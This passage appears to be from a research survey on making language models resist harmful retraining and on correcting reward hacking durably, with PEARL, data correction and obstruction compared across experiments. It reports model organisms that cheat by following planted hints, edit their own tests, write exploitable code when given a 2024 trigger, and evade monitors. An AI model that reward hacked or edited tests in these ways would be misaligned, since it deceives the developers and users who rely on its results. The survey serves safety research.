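| Null-space gate | None found on Alpaca questions | Not measured; the strictest threshold blocked 0% to 31% of harmless examples | Not measured |

The last column is empty because none of these experiments trained both a protected and an unprotected model on harmless data until they stopped improving. The private-mask method wasn't tested this way either, so its lower scores after fine-tuning could mean either that the protected model learns more slowly or that its performance has a lower limit.

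Results on harmful data give some indication of what such an experiment might find. With enough training or a higher learning rate, attackers overcame most of the resistance of both TAR and BECON. If these methods only delay the training they target, they probably only delay harmless training too, and a developer could compensate by training longer. TAR's damage from contaminated data may be an exception, because more training could make the model worse in that case.

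SpecDef and the gate are more likely to lower the final score. If SpecDef leaves no learning rate that works, a capability update will produce no improvement, however long it runs. The gate would limit only the skills whose examples it blocks. For a coding agent protected against editing its tests, the skill most at risk is probably honestly repairing failing programs.

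## Ways to keep the model trainable by its developer

How much lost trainability matters depends on who will train the model next. A developer that publishes the model's weights can keep a more trainable copy for itself. If the developer keeps the weights private, the resistance may mostly hinder its own later training.

### Whom the obstruction stops

When a developer publishes a model's weights, making the model resist retraining is meant to stop outsiders from retraining it harmfully. Casper and colleagues divide the users of concern into malicious and negligent ones. For reward hacking, the negligent ones probably matter more. Few people would want a coding agent that fakes its test results, but a company could produce one by training it with a carelessly designed grader. Resistance to retraining also works better against negligent users, because they don't try to get around it. Researchers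 who propose a defence often report that it withstands training on thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other people attack these defences, even the best hold for only several hundred training steps.

Customers use a closed model only through the developer's servers, so they can't change its weights. If the developer doesn't sell fine-tuning, making the model resist training hinders only the developer's own training. This resistance would add little protection against capability updates that revive reward hacking, because the developer can already discard them. It might help if the weights were stolen, although a thief able to retrain a large model could probably also undo SpecDef at the modest cost that Rosati and colleagues calculated.

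Paid fine-tuning services fall between these cases. The customer uploads data, and the provider trains a custom version of its model. In the arrangement that *Surgery* (2026) describes, the provider also hosts the custom model, so it is fully responsible for safety. Obstructing training would stop the customers, who are paying for a model that learns. SpecDef would make the service useless, but a more selective method such as BECON might let most jobs succeed.

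Whether the provider needs to make its model resist training depends on what other defences it can use. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) assumes that the provider can only prepare the model in advance, without seeing the customer's data or knowing how much of it is harmful. In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) assume that the provider also has full control of the training, which seems more realistic for a company that runs the training itself. Their method flattens the loss on harmful examples beforehand, then, during each customer's run, gives less weight to examples that look harmful. They note that preparing the model in advance only has to be done once, but that a fixed defence may fail against long training or high learning rates. The provider applies the weighting separately in each run, so the weighting doesn't require it to obstruct training of the model it keeps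 for its own use.

Reinforcement learning makes it harder for a provider to spot reward hacking in time. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* describes a service in which customers write their own reward functions or have another model grade the outputs. A customer could upload only ordinary coding problems, and the model could still learn to hack by finding a weakness in the customer's grader. Screening the upload would miss this, so the provider would have to inspect the model's attempts during training or test the finished model for hacking before the customer uses it.

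Some services give customers even more control. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service where the customer supplies the data, training code, loss and rewards. A provider that doesn't choose the loss is less able to down-weight suspicious examples, so its position is closer to that of a developer that releases open weights.

### Correcting a saved copy

A developer can avoid obstructing itself by making obstruction the last step before release:

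1. Save the finished model before obstructing it.
2. Obstruct a copy, test the copy and release it.
3. When someone finds a fault, correct the saved model.
4. Obstruct a copy of the corrected model and release it as a new version.

Corrections and capability updates then start from ordinary weights and run at normal speed.

With SpecDef, repeating the obstruction takes only seconds and leaves the model's outputs almost unchanged, so most behavioural tests of the corrected model should still be valid. The developer still needs to check that the new version resists training. Rosati and colleagues suggest choosing the layers and the multiplier through trial runs, as part of a certification process. These checks can be short because a strongly obstructed model usually collapses within a few dozen training steps. A developer that lost its saved copy could recover the weights, apart from rounding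 error, by multiplying the compensating layers back in.

TAR and BECON need a new training run for each release. Every round of TAR includes a 64-step simulated attack, so a 500-round run would take 32,000 attack steps in addition to the updates to the model itself. The run also changes the model's behavior, so the developer would have to repeat its tests on the obstructed version. TAR, for example, can reduce general ability and might weaken the correction just made. If corrections were frequent, the developer might be tempted to save several for one release, leaving users with known faults until then.

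The saved copy can still relearn reward hacking. If a capability update teaches it to edit tests again, the developer will have to notice and correct that in the usual way. Keeping a saved copy therefore makes sense when the aim is to stop outsiders from retraining the model to reward hack. A developer of a closed model with no fine-tuning customers would have little reason to make the obstructed copy.

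It also doesn't help people who already have the released copy, and there may be many of them. Casper and colleagues report more than 3 million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Suppose a company downloads an obstructed coding model and finds that it edits tests in the company's testing framework. The company can't easily train this behavior away, so it has to persuade the developer that the fault exists, wait for a new version, and check that the new version still does everything else the company needs.

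SpecDef is a partial exception, because users can merge the compensating layers too. A developer concerned only about accidents could publish instructions for doing so. But a user who removed the obstruction to fine-tune the model would also remove its protection against relapse, so SpecDef would serve mainly as a warning.

A developer could reduce the number of faults in a permanent release by running a trial first. Casper and colleagues discuss offering fine-tuning through the developer's own service before publishing the weights. They suggest that the developer would usually leave customers' data unrestricted during the trial, to see how people might realistically misuse the model. The developer could also learn which kinds of customer training bring back reward hacking while it can still correct the model.

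### Pre-training with a private mask

Private Mask Pre-Training slows all fine-tuning, but it gives the developer a secret that makes training easier for whoever holds it. The developer can't save an unobstructed copy of the model, because one never exists. To get one, the developer would have to pre-train a second model from scratch.

The secret is the mask, M, which records which 70% of the weights the developer trained. To choose it, Wang and colleagues mark the weights with the largest gradients at each step of a short warm-up, and fix the choice once successive versions overlap by at least 99% for five steps. They then go back to the random starting weights and pre-train on the full dataset, with each update as follows:

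θ_M ← θ_M − η · ∇L(θ_M)

θ_rest ← θ_rest

Because the unmarked weights still help compute the model's outputs, the marked weights adapt to them during pre-training. Ordinary fine-tuning disturbs this adaptation. Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect by moving a trained model's weights in random directions. The loss stayed low when they moved only the marked weights, but rose steeply even for small changes when they moved all the weights.

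The table gives fuller results for the 1.1-billion-parameter models on three language tasks, with fine-tuning done without the mask.

| Task | Training | Ordinary model | Masked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | None | 50.69% | 50.80% |
| | LoRA | 80.62% | 72.13% |
| | Full fine-tuning | 83.14% | 76.03% |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | None | 50.58% | 50.72% |
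| | LoRA | 78.73% | 62.47% |
| | Full fine-tuning | 79.37% | 63.75% |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | None | 36.84% | 38.66% |
| | LoRA | 82.10% | 74.66% |
| | Full fine-tuning | 86.51% | 78.20% |

The obstruction is much weaker on SST-2 and QQP than on QNLI. With full fine-tuning, the masked model improves about four-fifths as much as the ordinary model on those two tasks. So a customer's training that would normally revive reward hacking might still revive much of it. The gap persisted when Wang and colleagues tried other learning rates and longer training. A random mask of the same size obstructed fine-tuning less, so the choice of which weights to mask matters.

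The experiment barely tests whether the method preserves a capable model's abilities. Pre-training used about 164 million tokens (20,000 updates of 32 text blocks, each 256 tokens long), far fewer than a useful model of this size is normally trained on. Before fine-tuning, both models scored close to chance on SST-2 and QNLI, so they had almost no ability on those tasks to lose.

### Training with the mask

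A developer or trusted user who has the mask can fine-tune only the marked weights. Wang and colleagues found that this authorized training did as well as or better than unauthorized training on every task. They say it can "partially mitigate" the loss, so the mask doesn't restore normal trainability even for the developer. The four tasks with the largest improvements did not include QNLI, where the method had done the most damage, so much of the loss there probably remained.

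A related method gives some reason to think that secret-based training could work better. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADALOC, which takes a normally trained model and chooses a small set of influential weights as a key. The owner sets these weights to zero in the distributed copy and changes only these weights in later updates. An authorized user restores the model by putting the key's values back, and can receive an update as a new key without downloading the whole network again.

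In tests on six fairly small image and language models, training only the key matched or exceeded full fine-tuning. Without the key, accuracy on one image task with 100 categories fell to 1.02%, about the same as guessing. ADALOC therefore prevents people without the key from using the model as well as from training it. It might suit a company that licenses its model to selected customers, but not one that wants the public to use an open-weight release.

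Neither secret controls what the model learns. Running a capability update with the mask makes it easier for the model to learn coding, but also to relearn reward hacking. Private masks could therefore help a developer correct a model that others find hard to train, but they don't stop the developer's own flawed grader from reinforcing reward hacking. Wang and colleagues tested neither reinforcement learning nor corrective training, so it is unclear how well a masked model would respond to either.

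### Depending on whoever holds the secret

If the mask leaks, the developer can replace it only by pre-training a new model, because the mask is fixed at the start of pre-training. Copies already released would remain exposed. Each trusted user who receives the mask could leak it. The developer could avoid sharing it by running authorized training on its own servers, but it would then be operating a fine-tuning service, with the problems described above.

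Wang and colleagues considered whether an outsider could work out the mask from the model's gradients. They found that marked and unmarked weights overlap too much for an outsider to sort them reliably without knowing what share of the weights the developer marked. But they also observed that gradients close to zero mostly belong to unmarked weights, which might help a more determined outsider.

Publishing a corrected model could reveal most of the mask. If the developer uses the mask to make the correction, only the marked weights change, so anyone with both the old and new versions can compare them to see which weights changed. The developer could disguise the difference by slightly changing the unmarked weights too, but those changes are the most likely to damage the model. The method may therefore protect a single release much better than a model that the developer keeps correcting in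 public.

Even if the secret is well kept, users depend on one organization for every correction. Fine-tuning services already create this kind of dependence. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company stopped accepting new customers for self-serve fine-tuning in May 2026, and remaining customers will no longer be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Their custom models will keep running only until OpenAI retires the base models. A customer that discovers in February 2027 that its custom model is editing tests will not be able to correct it through the service.

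When a model has ordinary open weights, people other than its developer can repair it. Perplexity further trained DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model, to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship, and called the result *R1 1776*. It tested the new model on more than 1,000 examples covering sensitive topics. If DeepSeek had pre-trained R1 with a private mask, Perplexity would have had to ask DeepSeek for the mask or accept a weaker result, and DeepSeek might not have agreed that the model needed repair.

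The same could happen with reward hacking. A developer might dismiss a report of test-editing because the fault appears only in an unusual framework, or because it has moved on to a newer model. The developer could arrange for a third party to publish the mask if support ends, which would make independent repair easier. But publication would also make it easier for any user, including careless ones, to train the hacking back in.

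## Correcting reward hacking durably without obstructing training

A developer can make the correction more thorough instead of slowing the training that causes a relapse. In the two-response model, the aim is to push z, the leaning toward the hack, far down in as many situations as possible without shortening ∇z.

Researchers test such corrections on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a fault so that it can be studied. Most of the model organisms below learned their faults by imitating examples, so they resemble real reward hackers more in their behavior than in how they learned it.

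### How PEARL works

Once a correction has mostly worked, the model rarely starts to cheat, so it gets little practice at stopping partway. PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), the method proposed in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, provides that practice by starting some attempts in the middle of a bad response:

1. Sample 50 responses to each training prompt from the faulty model, and store those that a judge marks as showing the fault.
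2. Optionally, give the model a short round of supervised training on good answers.
3. Build several starting points for each prompt. One is the prompt alone, and the others add the opening of a stored bad response, cut off at a random place.
4. Let the current model write several continuations from each starting point, and reward the ones that recover.
5. Update the weights using only the newly written text, so that the model never learns to produce the bad opening.

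PEARL compares each continuation with the others from the same starting point:

A = clip((r − μ) / σ, −c, c)

Here r is the continuation's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and clipping keeps A between −c and c. If three of four continuations recover and earn +1 while the other cheats and earns −1, each recovery gets an A of about 0.6 and the cheat gets about −1.7. The full objective is:

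maximize over θ: E[(π_θ(y | x, s) / π_old(y | x, s)) · A] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

In this formula, x is the prompt, s is the borrowed opening (empty for an ordinary start) and y is the continuation. π_θ gives the probability of y under the current weights, and π_old gives it under the weights used to generate y. Training makes continuations with a positive A more likely. The KL term penalizes drift from a reference model, but β was zero in the main experiment on cheating. Without the borrowed openings, the method is essentially GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

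The openings give PEARL more groups it can use. Suppose a partly corrected model cheats 2% of the time when it starts from the prompt alone. In 92% of groups, all four attempts will be honest, so PEARL will have nothing to compare and will discard the group. If a borrowed opening raises the chance of cheating to 50%, only one group in eight will be all honest or all cheating.

For an agent that edits its tests, a stored opening might end just after the agent has changed an expected answer. To recover, the agent would have to restore the test file and fix the program. This would be harder to set up than a text exercise because the developer would also have to reset the whole working folder to its half-edited state before each attempt.

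PEARL's objective does not favour small gradients or high curvature, so the method is not designed to obstruct training. It could still do so as a side effect, and only experiments can show whether it does.

### A model that cheats by following hints

The main experiment used GPT-OSS-20B and multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. To teach the model to reward hack, the researchers trained it on 2,000 questions, 80% of which included a cue pointing to a wrong option. Some cues quoted a professor's supposed opinion, and others looked like leaked grading code. In the example responses, the reasoning mentioned the cue, continued as if solving the problem normally, and then gave the answer the cue pointed to.

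The exploit rate measures how often adding a cue makes a model switch to the planted answer on questions it answers correctly without the cue. The training raised this rate from 26.1% to 70.3%. The researchers then corrected the model on 1,000 other questions with cues, using either supervised examples of sound reasoning or rewards for the right answer.

To test whether the corrections would last, they trained each corrected model on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, half maths and half coding. The table shows averages over three runs, before and after this extra training.

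| Correction | Exploit rate | Accuracy without cues | Accuracy with cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.9% → 11.1% | 57.2% → 54.1% | 51.1% → 48.3% |
| GRPO | 6.6% → 12.4% | 56.1% → 55.4% | 50.8% → 49.1% |
| PEARL | 2.0% → 4.1% | 58.7% → 57.3% | 55.4% → 52.6% |

PEARL had the lowest exploit rate both before and after the extra training. But the rate roughly doubled with every method, so PEARL's advantage came from removing more of the reward hacking initially, not from slowing its return.

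The accuracy figures are only weak evidence that the model could still learn. PEARL's model kept most of its ability, but its scores fell slightly. On a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the same training raised PEARL's accuracy from 49.7% to 51.8% without cues and from 48.1% to 51.3% with them. The researchers report no scores on maths or coding problems like those in the training data, and no run in which the original model received the same training, so PEARL could have slowed learning without these tests detecting it.

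### Retraining the model to cheat

A harder test is to train the corrected model on the original cheating examples. The table shows exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B after training on 500 and 2,000 of these examples. In "supervised recovery", the model was given the same kind of half-finished bad responses as in PEARL, but learned to imitate a fixed sentence of regret followed by a good answer.

| Correction | Before retraining | 500 examples | 2,000 examples | Total rise in log-odds |
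|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 2.2 |
| Supervised recovery | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% | 1.8 |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 2.1 |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 2.6 |

PEARL ended with the least cheating. Supervised recovery did no better than ordinary supervised correction, so seeing half-finished cheating isn't enough by itself.

The last column, calculated from the published rates, converts the change into log-odds, the scale of z in the two-response model. On this scale, PEARL's model changed slightly more than the others, and it cheated less at the end because it started with a lower cheating rate. The conversion is rough because each rate is an average over many questions, but there is no sign in it that PEARL made the weights harder to change.

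This is bad for protection, since the retraining used 128 examples per update and 2,000 examples is therefore only about 16 updates. It is more encouraging for later correction, because a model that still responds to training toward cheating will probably respond to training away from it.

PEARL did not always last longest. On Qwen3-4B, the PEARL model and the supervised model both had exploit rates of about 7.5% after 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000 the supervised model cheated much less than the PEARL model. The researchers suggest that supervised examples work well here because they directly address an obvious cue. A developer who knows exactly what sets off a hack may therefore not need PEARL.

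The Qwen3-4B results also show why a low exploit rate after unrelated training can mislead. GRPO without a supervised warm-up failed to correct this model, leaving it with an exploit rate of 74.8% and an accuracy of 25.1% without cues. Training on the 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples then cut the exploit rate to 5.2% and raised accuracy to 50.8%. If unrelated training could remove that much cheating, the other Qwen models' low exploit rates after the same training are weak evidence of how durable their corrections were.

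### A fault with no obvious trigger

The researchers built another organism by training GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to coding. When a user said they were bored, for instance, it suggested taking expired medicine. On eight open-ended questions, 29.5% of its answers were misaligned.

There was no cue to target, so the corrections used 500 general safety prompts. GRPO and PEARL both started with a short supervised round. The table shows each model's share of misaligned answers as the researchers then retrained it on insecure code, with the original GPT-OSS-20B for comparison.

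| Model | Before retraining | 2,000 examples | 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.45% | 13.31% | 26.52% |
| Supervised correction | 3.83% | 7.21% | 14.82% |
| GRPO | 3.15% | 4.30% | 6.28% |
| PEARL | 1.02% | 1.15% | 1.67% |

PEARL's lower starting point doesn't explain this result, because its log-odds of a misaligned answer also rose less, by about 0.5 compared with 1.5 for supervised correction and 3.2 for the original model. Extra computation explains at most part of PEARL's advantage. PEARL generates up to three times as many attempts as GRPO, but in a separate comparison with equal numbers of attempts, GRPO reached 1.50% after 18,000 examples and PEARL reached 0.12%.

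The cause of this resistance matters for later correction. PEARL's model may have learned to write insecure code without the habit spreading to its other answers, in which case other training could still work normally. Or it may have learned less from the retraining data overall, which would look more like obstruction. The published scores measure its answers to questions, not the security of its code, so they can't show which happened.

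There are also reasons to be cautious about the low misalignment rates. GPT-4o-mini both supplied PEARL's reward and graded the final answers, although three other graders also found very few misaligned answers. More seriously, the questions don't resemble coding tasks, so they could miss the kind of cue-dependent fault described in *Conditional misalignment*. This concern applies less to the hint experiment because its tests included the cues.

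### Whether a correction reaches other faults

Blocking changes to a wide range of behaviour can preserve hacks that nobody has found, but a correction with wide effects could remove them. He, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models* (an earlier version of the PEARL paper), using a model with two faults. It followed misleading hints, and it wrote exploitable code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024.

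Correcting the hint-following with supervised training cut cheating to 0.8% but lowered the coding fault only from 100% to 86.0%. PEARL, trained on the same hints, cut cheating to 1.6% and the coding fault to 46.5%, close to the original model's 45.5%. GRPO did about as well, so the benefit seems to come from reinforcement learning in general, not from PEARL's borrowed openings.

This depended on training all the weights. With LoRA, PEARL left the coding fault at 87.5%. These results come from single runs, but they suggest that a developer who wants a correction to reach undiscovered hacks should avoid restricting which weights can change.

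### Replacing hacks with honest answers

*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) examines what to do with bad examples found in a training set. In one experiment, Epifano trained Qwen2.5-14B on 605 demonstrations of reward hacking, mixed with the same number of harmless examples. The demonstrations came from School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of tasks with exploitable grading rules, such as a thank-you note graded by how many grateful phrases it contains.

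A judge scored the models' hacking from 0 to 100 on 150 new tasks. The original model scored 20.9 and the trained one 63.5. Epifano then repeated the training with a quarter of the hacks either deleted or replaced.

| Treatment of 151 hacks | Effect on hacking score | Share of answers that clearly hacked |
|---|---|---|
| Left in | None (score of 63.5) | 71% |
| Deleted | 0.2 points lower than leaving them in | 71% |
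| Replaced with honest answers to the same tasks | 21.0 points lower than deleting them | 39% |
| Replaced with honest answers to other tasks | 22.2 points lower than deleting them | 36% |

Honest examples undid about half of the learned hacking even though 454 hacks remained in the data. Replacing hacks with honest answers to the same tasks also worked better than deleting them, by 14.7 points. With three runs per treatment, the size of the effect is uncertain, and the 95% interval for same-task replacement is 7.9 to 34.0 points. The result narrowly missed the 21.3-point reduction that Epifano had required in advance. The test tasks resembled the training tasks, and the experiment left out the dataset's coding examples.

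All of this work changed the data before training, so it shows more about preventing hacking than removing it. Epifano tested repair after training on a different model organism, which had learned to give bad medical advice and produced misaligned answers 28.5% of the time. After 107 more training steps on corrected medical answers, the rate fell to 2.4%. Correct answers to other medical questions lowered it to 2.5%, but ordinary chat data lowered it only to 14.9%. The repaired models' medical answers still scored 10 to 13 points below the original model's. Epifano did not test whether the repair would survive further training.

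To repair reward hacking this way, a developer would train the model on honest answers to tasks that invite hacking. An obstruction targets the same prompts, so by the shared-gradient argument it would weaken the repair too. For example, if an obstruction slowed the medical repair a hundredfold, the repair would take more than 10,000 steps instead of 107.

### When training rewards the hack again

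All the retraining tests above used supervised examples. A capability update could instead train the corrected model using a flawed grader, which would keep rewarding any hack the model tried. No published test of PEARL covers this case.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, reinforcement learning in hackable coding environments raised GPT-OSS-20B's hacking rate from 3% to 38% on tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. Models trained beforehand never to game an evaluation also learned to hack. Continuing to reward them for following their rules did not reduce the hacking, and monitors caught a smaller share of their hacks than of the original model's. But they still hacked less on simple text tasks, so some of the earlier training survived outside the environments that rewarded hacking.

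A developer can also change the reward. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a coding testbed for reward hacking, tested a fixed penalty for each detected hack on a Qwen model that had already learned to hack. The penalty suppressed hacking while performance on the real task kept improving. Larger penalties also reduced hacking on other coding benchmarks, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on another. This approach depends on reliable detection, since a model could learn to hack in ways the detector misses.

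Filtering the hacks out of the supervised data beforehand also kept hacking near zero throughout reinforcement learning. Epifano's deletions may have failed because they left three quarters of the hacks in place.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a recent language model, describes a combination of these ideas. During an intermediate stage of training, its developers added examples of reasoning that left the original error visible and corrected it explicitly, and they report that this improved alignment. They also removed later versions of the code from repair tasks so that an agent could not look up the real fix there, and had a separate agent search for remaining exploits until it found none. Cleaning the tasks this way reduces the pressure to relearn reward hacking without making the weights harder to train.

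### How lasting correction compares with obstruction

The table compares these methods with obstruction on four criteria. The experiments used different faults, models and training settings, so the numbers don't support a direct ranking.

| Measure | PEARL | Correcting the data | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relapse under direct retraining | Hints: 2.0% to 21.8% after 2,000 examples. Insecure code: 1.0% to 1.7% after 18,000 | Not measured | Most SpecDef runs collapsed. BECON's harmful score rose from 1.00 after 5 epochs to 27.47 after 20 |
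| Relapse under unrelated training | Hints: 2.0% to 4.1%. Insecure code: almost no change | Not measured | TAR: little recovery of blocked knowledge after economics training |
| Ability kept | Hints, without cues: 58.7%, against 57.5% for the original GPT-OSS-20B; 49.7% against 53.8% for Qwen3-4B | Medical repair: answer quality 10 to 13 points below the original | Benchmark losses of at most 1 point for SpecDef, up to 4.6 for BECON and 12.6 for TAR |
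| Openness to a new correction | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured on a corrected reward hacker |

Obstruction's clearest advantage is against direct retraining, which a strong setting of SpecDef can stop completely. PEARL reduced hint-cheating far below its original level, but a few retraining updates brought much of it back. However, PEARL's models kept learning from their training data, at least in the hint experiment, whereas the strongest obstruction leaves a model barely able to learn.

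The measurements missing from the last row matter most for the tradeoff. Finke and colleagues found that tamper-resistance training made an unwanted behaviour harder to remove, so training a model to resist relearning reward hacking could also obstruct later correction. The nearest evidence on lasting corrections comes from *An Emergent Mirage*, in which Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky and safe financial advice.

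A correction can appear durable because of a superficial difference in the data. In initial results, 40 safe examples seemed to repair most of the damage, and further risky advice did not bring it back, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared and risky advice could misalign the repaired model again. Tests of PEARL or any similar method should therefore control for length and style.

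Their cycles also used the same fault each time. To test openness to a new correction, researchers would need to correct one hack with PEARL, find or introduce a different one, and count the steps needed to remove it. Running the same second correction on a model given only ordinary supervised correction, and on an obstructed model, would show how much of any delay came from each method. If PEARL's model needed no more steps than the supervised one, it would have avoided the tradeoff for that hack.
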